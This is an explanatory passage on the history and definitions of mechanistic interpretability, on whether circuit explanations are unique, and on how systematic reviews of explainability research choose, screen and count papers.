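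A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. In the loan model, the inputs for income and debt, the unit h1 and the score form a circuit that accounts for every decision. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text, and the best-known circuit in language models involves a kind called induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", some heads locate an earlier "A", others pick out the token that followed it, and the model predicts "B".

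Language researchers had meanwhile been studying what language models learned since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns and single neurons. This field had a popular workshop by 2018 and a track at a major conference by 2020. Olah and other researchers turned to language models in 2021 with an approach that was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it largely continued existing work on language.

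Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed advanced AI could threaten human survival and understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, which many language researchers didn't read. The language researchers complained that the newcomers ignored earlier papers. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

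### Four uses of the term

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its activations
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work
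- **Broad cultural:** any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models

The broad technical use probably grew out of the narrow one because reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the broad cultural use partly to incentives. The newer community attracted students and millions of dollars in grants, so language researchers had reason to adopt its name.

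Under the narrow cultural use, a paper counts because of who wrote it. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers this way when they describe the two communities, looking at how the lead authors entered the field and which conferences they are close to. Amnesic probing intervenes on BERT's activations to test whether BERT uses a property, so it fits the narrow technical use, but not the cultural one because it came from the language-processing community. A paper from the newer community that only lists which texts activate each latent of a sparse autoencoder makes no causal claim, so it fits only the cultural use.

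In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda does not strictly define mechanistic interpretability but says it "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counts activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, as mechanistic. He excludes ROME, a method for rewriting facts, although its developers used activation patching to decide where to edit. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as a sign that the distinction had become untenable. One could defend it on the ground that patching tests how a model works while editing changes what it does, but that defense relies on a difference in purpose rather than culture.

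The original contrast with saliency maps has weakened too, since mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution. The communities have also moved closer together. Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, and Naomi Saphra co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, which traces the field's history back to research on neural networks in the 1980s.

### Two attempts at an exact definition

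According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer one that sets four conditions for an explanation:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools and software around it. Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't qualify.
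- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A mechanistic explanation would say that heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart.
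- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show it to be wrong. For example, the claim that the lender's score depends only on h1 would fail if changing h2 changed the score.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's. For example, one could calculate the lender's score by taking the larger of income and debt and then subtracting debt. This gives the right score for every applicant, but the network never computes the larger of the two amounts. They would call this account behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

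In their survey, Barez and colleagues set two criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers must engage with the model's internals, such as its activations, components or weights, and not just relate inputs to outputs. Researchers must also make causal claims, which means intervening and showing that one thing produces another. Barez and colleagues don't always apply these criteria. They later define mechanistic interpretability as studying a model "by examining its internal computations" in relation to its behaviour, and do not mention intervention. They also say that training-data attribution meets neither criterion, but cover it in depth because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis.

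The table applies both definitions to the methods from earlier sections. Barez and colleagues discuss all of these methods except counterfactual explanations, and they explicitly exclude input attribution and plain probes. The verdicts in the last column follow from the wording of the four conditions.

| Method | Barez and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | No, it does not show how the model uses the inputs | No, it skips the steps between input and output |
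| Counterfactual explanation | No, it changes only the input | No, it shows that the output would change but not how |
| Probe alone | No, it shows only a correlation | No, for the same reason |
| Probe followed by intervention | Yes | Only as part of an account that covers every step |
| Steering | Yes, if it tests a causal claim about the internals | Only as part of such an account, and only if the model itself uses the direction |

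The definitions agree about the first three methods and differ over the last two. Suppose researchers use a steering vector to make a model's replies more polite. They have worked with the model's internals and shown a causal effect, which meets Barez and colleagues' definition. But they haven't explained how the model gets from a user's message to the vector's direction, or from that direction to polite words, so the explanation has gaps. Barez and colleagues accept that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

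The conclusion about attribution applies only to input attribution. Component attribution can meet both of Barez and colleagues' criteria, for example when researchers measure a unit's contribution by replacing its activation.

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a similar definition, which requires a complete chain from end to end, would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads. That work doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting it. A reviewer who applied the four conditions strictly would therefore leave out some of the research that gave the field its name.

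Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability much more broadly, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They accept methods that only observe a model, so their survey includes plain probes. Whether a probing paper counts as mechanistic can therefore depend on which survey a reviewer follows.

### How much an intervention establishes

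Even the weaker requirement, that a claim be causal, needs care because different interventions on the same neurons can support different conclusions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. This looks like good evidence that the selected neurons hold information about capitals.

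Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons could hardly have encoded which capital was right. The model depended on the neurons, but apparently not for knowledge of particular capitals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a test from Jacqueline Harding that helps to separate these cases. Activations represent a property only if three things hold:

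- They carry information about the property.
- The model uses that information.
- Someone can change the activations so that the model mistakes an input for one that has the property.

The postcode in h2 meets only the first requirement. A probe alone tests only for information, but following it with suitable interventions can test for all three requirements.

### Whether the label marks a real difference

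Williams and colleagues accept that people use the label for a particular community, but they choose a broader use that includes earlier work on language and vision. They distinguish mechanistic interpretability by its search for mechanisms, meaning parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Biologists and neuroscientists look for the same kind of explanation. It is useful in practice because knowing which parts produce a behaviour helps researchers work out how to change it.

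The loan model supports this reply, because a mechanistic account of it includes the rule that the score can never fall below zero, which one applicant's attributions don't reveal. Mechanistic researchers therefore need evidence about the steps inside the network, which input attribution doesn't provide.

This defends the technical uses of the term but not the cultural ones, since a researcher's community is no guide to the evidence in a particular paper. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behavioural research as the opposite of mechanistic research. Researchers usually learn what a component does by altering it and watching how the model's behaviour changes, and a model's mistakes in unusual cases can suggest which algorithm it uses.

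### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence may fit more than one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

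The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its activations, so there were more than 45,000 explanations in total.

For example, suppose a unit has two binary inputs and its activation is their sum, so it is 0, 1 or 2. Two readings fit these activations perfectly. The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true".

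Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each could be running. They changed an algorithm's intermediate values, made the corresponding changes in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. This test relies on interventions, so requiring causal evidence does not by itself guarantee a unique explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

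The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, although going beyond four functions made no clear further difference. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so the counts from these tiny networks may not carry over to them.

Yavuz looked for alternatives in three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France. In 17 of these, two non-overlapping subsets of the neurons each produced the same result. Activations from unrelated questions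 also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. The experiment tested sets of neurons but did not trace the connections between them.

Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests were able to detect a difference, since they did so in networks trained to switch between two separate rules.

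*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A difference in structure therefore doesn't settle whether two circuits are different mechanisms. Researchers have to test what each circuit does, including on inputs they did not use to find it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has one ideal explanation. They argue that if an account predicts the activations at every layer, it would be a miracle for it to be badly wrong. The XOR results weaken this argument, because incompatible accounts all passed the tests. They could reply that many of the 85 circuits leave out units that are active in the full network, and so don't describe what the network computes. That would rule out many candidates, but it would still be unclear whether a unit computes AND or OR when both readings fit.

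Others doubt that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists, similarly, can study organs, cells or molecules without asking which level is the real one. But accounts of an organ and of its cells can both be true, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level and for the same purpose, many of which contradict one another. Researchers who say they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour should therefore report which alternatives they tested.

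## How published reviews have drawn the line

Reviewers of explainability research seldom state whether probing or steering counts. They usually settle this before reading any papers, through their choice of search string, conferences or review question. Two reviews with similar definitions can therefore collect very different sets of papers. Their findings can also differ greatly, with estimates of the share of papers that test explanations on people ranging from 0.7% to 22%.

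### Searching by keyword

Jacovi's XAI-Scholar collection has 5,199 papers and runs to the end of 2022. In the first search, a paper's title and abstract had to contain at least two of 20 keywords, none of which covers probing or steering.

The two-keyword rule widens this gap. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)" counts as two matches, so papers that use it pass easily. A probing paper whose abstract contains only the keyword "interpretability" fails. It could still be added later, because Jacovi took 766 papers from hand-made reading lists and picked another 648 by hand from the 2,000 works that the collection cited most. Both steps favour well-known papers, so an obscure probing study had almost no chance of being added.

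Jacovi then followed citations to and from the collected papers, kept every paper that passed the same two-keyword test, and found 709 more. The first search missed these papers even though they contained the keywords, so vocabulary explains only part of the gap between that search and the final collection. Jacovi chose the keywords to maximise recall but did not measure it, and checked precision only on a sample from the first search.

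Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian for three months and found 18,254 papers in Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints. Their search string contains no technique names, so even a paper on SHAP matches only if it includes a phrase such as "explainable AI".

The same search string can admit a steering paper by accident. It matches "AI Transparency" in the subtitle of Zou and colleagues' paper proposing representation engineering, "A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency". Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* has no match in its title because the string includes "interpretable" and "interpretability" but not "interpreting".

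A keyword also doesn't show what a paper is about. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) examined this problem for CSET in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, using 13 terms associated with trustworthy AI, including "explainability", "interpretability", "security" and "bias". At least one term appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 papers, 14% of the AI papers in their database from 2010 to 2021. For each term, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021.

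Nearly two-thirds of the papers that mentioned "bias" used it in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" inside a network, rather than to mean unfair treatment. "Security" appeared in a paper on monitoring crops that mentioned food security, and "resilience" appeared in work on monitoring pigs. Counting all 322,209 papers as research on trustworthy AI would considerably overestimate the size of the field.

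"Explainability" did much better, as most of the papers that used it were about identifying how a model makes decisions. This fits Jacovi's 99% precision, although heavily cited papers may use the word more carefully than others. Searches for explainability research therefore seem to return few unrelated papers, and their main weakness is that they miss relevant work.

### Choosing the conferences first

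Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched only the titles of papers from twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, and 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model, and 312 introduced a new one.

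Nauta and colleagues treated explainability and interpretability as the same thing so that they would not miss papers over terminology, but they still missed some because they searched only titles. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* both appeared at conferences on the list in those years, but neither title contains any of the three word stems. Nauta and colleagues credit the second paper with introducing one of the tests in their catalogue, although their search could not have returned it.

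The review's definition of an explanation covers a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior", which leaves room for probing. Hewitt and Liang's paper on probing even has "Interpreting" in its title. But it appeared at EMNLP, a language-processing conference that is not among the twelve venues the review covers, so the choice of venues excluded it regardless of the definition.

Moshkovitz and colleagues drew their 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model screened only papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable".

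Their definition of explainable AI covers only post-hoc methods, but on average across the conferences, the language model classified half of the papers it assessed as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations. They had included the two words about interpretability to avoid missing post-hoc work that uses them, such as mechanistic interpretability.

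The language model also answered questions about each paper's topic, with separate questions for feature attribution, data attribution, concept-based explanations and mechanistic interpretability, but none for counterfactuals, probing or steering. The collection may contain many probing papers, but the published results don't show how many.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader definition for research on language processing. The definition covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally, including studies of their limitations and robustness. The team identified papers by their track (subject category) at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in the field, rather than by searching for words. They found 477 papers on "interpretability and analysis" from 2018 to 2023.

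This definition clearly includes probing. Mosbach and colleagues also asked 138 people who work on language processing which papers had influenced them. Of the papers that more than one person named, 24% involved probing and over a third analysed a model's representations. A review based on Jacovi's keywords could therefore miss much of the work that these researchers find most useful. But Mosbach and colleagues' definition also admits papers that measure when a model fails without explaining why. One respondent objected that it was too broad.

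### Narrowing the scope on purpose

Sarpong and Commey leave out counterfactual, concept-based and mechanistic work, except where it helps show the limits of attribution. They wanted to compare the mathematical assumptions behind methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, and counterfactuals and circuits don't divide predictions this way. Several of their search strings combine terms such as "feature attribution" or "SHAP" with words such as "axiom" or "completeness".

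Sarpong and Commey selected 105 works for their role in the comparison, such as introducing a method or documenting a failure, and did not try to cover the whole literature. It would therefore be unfair to criticise their survey for omitting probing. For the same reason, its counts can't show what is common in the field. For example, 56 of the 105 works introduce a method, which reflects how Sarpong and Commey chose them.

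Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, investigated how often researchers call a model explainable just because they applied an attribution method to it. They searched Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2022 that used words such as "explainable" and cited SHAP or LIME. After screening, they kept 187 papers that applied a model to a practical problem. In 152 of these (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations at all.

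Nauta and colleagues' results look much better. Only 33% of the papers that introduced a method relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. The difference is probably due mainly to the kinds of papers reviewed. Researchers who propose a new method at a major conference have to persuade referees that it works, whereas a medical team that runs SHAP on its model may treat it as a finished tool. Mainali and Weber's data support this. Researchers evaluated the explanations in 16 of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, but in only 10 of the 102 that used the SHAP library.

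In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic measures of explanation quality and excluded evaluation with human participants. They first searched databases for existing surveys, then followed references back to the papers that had introduced each measure. This approach can find papers regardless of their terminology, as long as a paper in the chain of references cites them. They screened 866 papers in full and kept 362.

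These reviews treat counterfactual explanations differently. Dembinsky and colleagues classify them as explanations by example. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations by format and have no category for counterfactuals, so a counterfactual written as a sentence would count as text. Jacovi uses "counterfactual explanation" as a keyword, and Sarpong and Commey exclude the topic. As a result, readers can't tell from the published totals how many papers study counterfactuals.

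The table compares the eight reviews.

| Review | How the reviewers found papers | What they kept | Papers | Probing and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | Two of 20 keywords, then reading lists and citations | Work on explaining AI systems, whatever its authors call it | 5,199 | No keyword, but some papers may have entered by other routes |
| Suh and colleagues | Phrases such as "explainable AI" in titles and abstracts | Every match, apart from reviews and papers not in English | 18,254 | Only with a matching phrase |
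| Nauta and colleagues | Three word stems in titles, at 12 conferences | Papers that introduce, apply or evaluate an explanation method | 361 | Only with a matching title |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Four words in abstracts, at three conferences | Papers that claim to be mainly about explainability | 617 | Possible, but not counted separately |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Submission tracks at two conferences | Work that aims to understand language systems | 477 | Included |
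| Sarpong and Commey | Terms for attribution, combined with words such as "axiom" | Works with a role in comparing attribution methods | 105 | Outside the scope |
| Mainali and Weber | "Explainable" and similar words, plus a citation of SHAP or LIME | Papers that apply a model and a post-hoc method | 187 | Only in papers that also cite SHAP or LIME |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Earlier surveys and their references | Papers that introduce an automatic measure of explanation quality | 362 | No separate category |

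### How many papers test explanations on people

Three of the reviews estimate how many papers include a test with human participants, and their answers are far apart.

| Review | Papers counted | How the reviewers detected tests with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 keyword matches from about a decade | A second search string, then reading the 253 matches | 0.7% |
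| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three conferences, 2023 to 2025 | A language model's answer about each paper | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, from 12 conferences, 2014 to 2020 | Reading every paper | 22% |

The lowest figure results mostly from how Suh and colleagues searched for user studies. Their second search string requires a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". It doesn't include "study", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 nurses" would not match on that phrase. The string also misses papers that describe a user study only in the main text.

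The second search returned 253 papers. Suh and colleagues read them, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested explanations on people. They divided 128 by 18,254 to get 0.7%. Even if all 253 papers had included such a test, the result would have been 1.4%, so this method could not have produced a figure of 11% or 22%, whatever the other 18,001 papers contain.

Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search was badly wrong and ten times as many papers had tested explanations on people, the share would still be only 7%. But Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure is about 15 times theirs, and Nauta and colleagues' is about 30 times. Suh and colleagues cite Nauta and colleagues' finding that one paper in five evaluates explanations with users, but do not explain why their own result is so much lower. Their evidence shows that at least 128 papers tested explanations on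 people, but it does not support the claim in their title that fewer than 1% do so.

They report that 13 of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and that many relied on weak questions, such as asking people whether they found a method explainable. Even an accurate count of user studies is therefore a poor measure of how good the evidence is.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the kinds of papers each collection includes. Suh and colleagues' total includes papers that apply existing methods, and Mainali and Weber's results suggest that researchers evaluate explanations less often in such papers. Estimating how much these papers lower the figure would require reading a sample of the unread papers.

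The difference between 11% and 22% is harder to explain, because both teams looked beyond titles and abstracts. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, as about 77% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' papers did. Even if every user study in the newer collection came from one of those papers, the share among them would be only 14%, so this difference in scope can't explain the whole gap.

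The choice of conferences may explain much of the rest. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their procedure to 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, both of which are among Nauta and colleagues' twelve conferences. The share with user studies was 19% at CVPR and 20% at ACL, close to Nauta and colleagues' figure. Moshkovitz and colleagues report analysing 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but these percentages correspond to 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56. With so few papers, the true shares could be much higher or lower.

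The period could matter too. Nauta and colleagues found that the share stayed around 20% each year, while in Moshkovitz and colleagues' data it was between 9% and 11% at each of the six conferences. Neither collection shows a clear trend, but user studies could have become less common between the two periods. One possible reason is that the growth of mechanistic interpretability added many papers that had no reason to test anything on the public. To find out, someone would have to apply the same procedure to papers from both periods.

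The language model may also have made mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few answers checked, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Those answers were also spread over 20 questions, so they give almost no information about the model's accuracy on the user-study question. Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves but ignored appendices, so they may have missed some user studies.

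Changing which topics count as explainability would also change the share of papers with a user study. If a reviewer removed the 19% of papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review that are about mechanistic interpretability, and none of those had a user study, the share would rise from 11% to about 13%. If the reviewer instead added 300 probing papers without user studies, it would fall to about 7%. Both changes are much smaller than the difference between Suh and colleagues' result and the other two.

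Smaller reviews give an even wider range. Suh and colleagues cite one that found no tests with people in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and another that found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Their results support only the claim that roughly 10% to 20% of explainability papers at large AI conferences report a test with people.

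### What researchers publish and what people use

The boundary has a larger effect on claims about which methods dominate. Feature attribution was only the third most common topic in Moshkovitz and colleagues' collection. The same team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used or studied post-hoc methods, and there attribution came first by a wide margin.

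| Type of method | Share of papers | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 29.4% |
| Counterfactual explanations | not counted | 26.5% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Data attribution | about 2% | 8.8% |

These figures are compatible because the language model classified each paper by its main topic, while respondents could name every type of method in their project. Someone can also run SHAP without publishing anything about attribution. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) or because it was popular (47%), and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. An older method with good software can therefore remain popular while researchers write about newer ones.

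The survey results also depend on whom Moshkovitz and colleagues counted. They left nine of the 43 respondents out of the main analysis because those nine had used only models that are interpretable by design. Including them lowers the share using attribution from 71% to 56%. About 70% of the 34 respondents in the main analysis worked in academia, so the survey doesn't show what is typical in industry.

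The ranking of approaches among the papers varies by conference. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 8% of the explainability papers at ICML in 2023 and 30% at ICLR in 2025. Attribution was more common than mechanistic interpretability at CVPR, a computer vision conference (23% against 8%), but less common at ACL, a language processing conference (9% against 27%), although both sets of papers were small. A reviewer who covered only one of these two fields could conclude that the less common approach there is a minor topic.

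Nauta and colleagues found that feature importance was the most common type of explanation in papers from 2014 to 2020. The two reviews aren't enough to show whether researchers have since moved from attribution to concepts and mechanisms, though they may well have. Nauta and colleagues had no category for mechanistic interpretability, and they counted heatmaps, which often display attributions, separately from feature importance.

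Excluding concept-based and mechanistic work from explainability research would leave between 50% and 69% of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' collection, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If all the attribution papers remained, their share would rise from 18% to between 26% and 36%, and attribution would move from third place to first among the topics they counted.

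## Setting and reporting the scope of a review

Because the inclusion rule can move feature attribution from third place to first, reviewers should write theirs down before they search and be ready to defend it. There are four basic kinds of rule:

- **Label:** the authors call their work explainability or interpretability research.
- **Technique:** the paper uses a method from a fixed list.
- **Purpose:** the paper aims to help someone understand a model.
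- **Evidence:** the paper shows how inputs influence a model's output, what a classifier can decode from its activations, or what happens when someone changes them.

### The paper's own label

Moshkovitz and colleagues defend the label rule by arguing that, without a formal definition, reviewers can only go by what each paper's authors claim. The rule is also quick to apply, because the claim is usually in the abstract and two readers will seldom disagree about it.

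Suraj Srinivas, one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, acknowledges the drawback in the blog post *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), remarking that any paper becomes interpretability research as soon as its authors call it that. The field's boundary can then depend on which terms are in fashion. Suppose one team publishes a probing experiment in 2018 as "analysis" and another repeats it in 2026 as "interpretability". The label rule counts only the second paper, so a chart of papers per year would show growth that is partly due to renaming. Jacovi notes that the vocabulary of explainable AI is much younger than the research.

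Reviewers can define explainability themselves and apply that definition consistently, so the lack of an agreed definition is also a weaker argument than it looks. Relying on labels still requires judgement, since reviewers have to decide whether words such as "transparency" count as explainability.

Jacovi's definition includes a paper that never mentions explanation only if others treat it as explainability research. This helps with well-known older papers, but not with obscure ones that nobody has classified.

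The label rule makes most sense when the review is about claims of explainability, for example whether researchers who call a model explainable have tested that claim.

### A list of techniques

Reviewers who use a list of techniques to select papers can find them regardless of how their authors describe them. They would include a paper on recourse that never uses the word "explainability", and another team could easily repeat the selection.

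However, lists go out of date. Jacovi's 2022 list has no term for steering. Listed techniques can also serve purposes other than explanation, as when a lender uses SHAP only to reduce 200 inputs to 20. A list therefore works best for a narrow review of methods with the same mathematics, such as Sarpong and Commey's survey of additive attribution.

### The purpose of the work

The purpose rule can separate an auditor who changes h1 to learn how the lender's model works from a lender who changes it to approve more loans. But authors often have several purposes or describe them vaguely. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 survey respondents what their explanations were for, 59% mentioned understanding patterns in datasets, 59% mentioned trust, and 53% mentioned debugging. People who look for patterns in data may want to learn about a disease or a market instead of the model. A strict purpose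 rule would exclude their work even though it uses explainability methods.

Reviewers can apply the rule more easily by checking whether a paper specifies what is being explained and to whom, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend to researchers. A paper that makes neither clear fails the test. The claim "this shows auditors whether the score depends on the postcode" would pass, but "this increases trust in AI" would not.

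### The kind of evidence

The evidence rule depends on what researchers did, not on how they describe it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies methods similarly, using Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual reasoning. It counts probing and feature attribution as associational, and it counts replacing activations, removing components and adding steering vectors as interventions. It also warns that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports.

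Grouping attribution with probing is debatable because occlusion, an attribution method, changes an input and reruns the model, which is an intervention. Sarpong and Commey also call most attribution methods associational, but they are contrasting them with causal claims about what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. A review of how models behave should probably keep input influence as a separate category.

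Reviewers applying this rule often have to read the full paper, because an abstract may not show whether the researchers intervened on the model. The rule also admits work that isn't aimed at understanding a model, since almost any steering paper measures the effect of changing activations. It is also unclear how the rule applies to models that people can read directly.

### Six papers under four rules

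Consider six invented papers:

- A medical team predicts kidney failure with a model it calls "explainable", reports SHAP values, and concludes that a certain protein deserves further study.
- An algorithm finds the cheapest way for a refused applicant to get a loan. The abstract mentions "recourse" but not explainability.
- Researchers train a probe to find out whether a language model encodes syntax, and call the work "linguistic analysis".
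- A company creates a steering vector for a friendlier tone and reports only how friendly the replies became.
- A team presents a short decision tree for credit decisions as an "interpretable model".
- Researchers add a misleading hint to exam questions and check whether a language model that follows the hint mentions it in its written reasoning. They call this a test of "faithfulness".

For the technique rule, suppose the list contains attribution, counterfactual explanations and recourse, probing, and steering.

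| Paper | Label | Technique | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical study with SHAP values | In | In | Out, it is about the disease | In, input influence |
| Recourse algorithm | Out | In | Borderline | In, input influence |
| Probe for syntax | Out | In | In | In, decodable information |
| Steering vector for tone | Out | In | Out | In, causal effect |
| Short decision tree | In | Out | In | Out, people read the rule directly |
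| Test of written reasoning | Out | Out | In | In, input influence |

Each of the six papers qualifies under at least one rule and fails another. The label rule admits two papers and the evidence rule admits five. The technique and purpose rules clearly agree only about the probing paper. If a reviewer narrowed the evidence rule to causal effects inside the model, it would admit only the steering paper, which does not try to explain anything.

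The recourse algorithm is borderline because it gives applicants steps to take but may not teach them anything about the model. Some steering research is also harder to classify than the invented paper. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) presents activation steering as part of "practical explainability", on the grounds that people need to act on what an explanation shows them. A reviewer using the purpose rule would have to check whether steering the model teaches people anything about how it works.

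A broad review would probably do best to use all four rules for different jobs. Reviewers can take search terms from the list of techniques and use the purpose rule to choose which papers to include. They can then group the included papers by kind of evidence and record each paper's label, so that readers can see how the results would change if only self-described explainability papers counted. Of the six papers, this procedure would keep those on the probe, the decision tree and the test of written reasoning. Reviewers would have to decide whether to include the one on recourse.

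### How much the search misses

To estimate recall, reviewers need a set of relevant papers that they found without using the search string, for example from reading lists or by asking specialists. Suppose they collect 50 such papers, and the string finds 30. Estimated recall is 30/50, or 60%. (All the numbers in this example and in the examples about coders and user studies below are invented.)

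Overall recall can hide large differences between topics. If a search string finds 24 of 25 known papers on attribution or counterfactuals and 6 of 25 on probing or steering, its overall recall is 60%, but its recall is 96% for the first group and 24% for the second. The search would be good enough for a review of attribution but not for a review of explainability in general.

With only 50 papers, the estimate is also imprecise. Even if they were a random sample of the relevant literature, true recall could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. Known papers tend to be famous ones, which are easier to find, so the true figure may well be lower. If the reviewers add terms until the search string finds all 50, they need a fresh set of papers to test it on.

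Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, provides its editors with a checklist that includes questions about whether the search strategy fits the research question and whether the concepts are too narrow or too broad. A search string that contains "SHAP" and "saliency" but no term for probing might fit a review of attribution but be too narrow for a review of explainability.

### Whether two people apply the rule alike

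Reviewers can test an inclusion rule by having two people apply it separately to the same papers. Suppose they screen 100 papers. Both include 40, both exclude another 40, and they disagree about 20, with each of them including 10 that the other excludes. They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

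Each person includes half of the papers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa can be misleading when most papers are irrelevant, as they usually are after a broad search. Suppose the two people still agree on 80 papers, but both include only 5 and both exclude 75. Chance agreement rises to 0.745, and kappa falls to about 0.22. For this reason, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In this example, AC1 is about 0.73.

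The two people agreed on only 5 of the 25 papers that at least one of them wanted to include, so their overall agreement is less reassuring than it looks. For a review, agreement on these papers matters more than agreement on obviously irrelevant ones, so reviewers should publish the four underlying counts along with any summary statistic.

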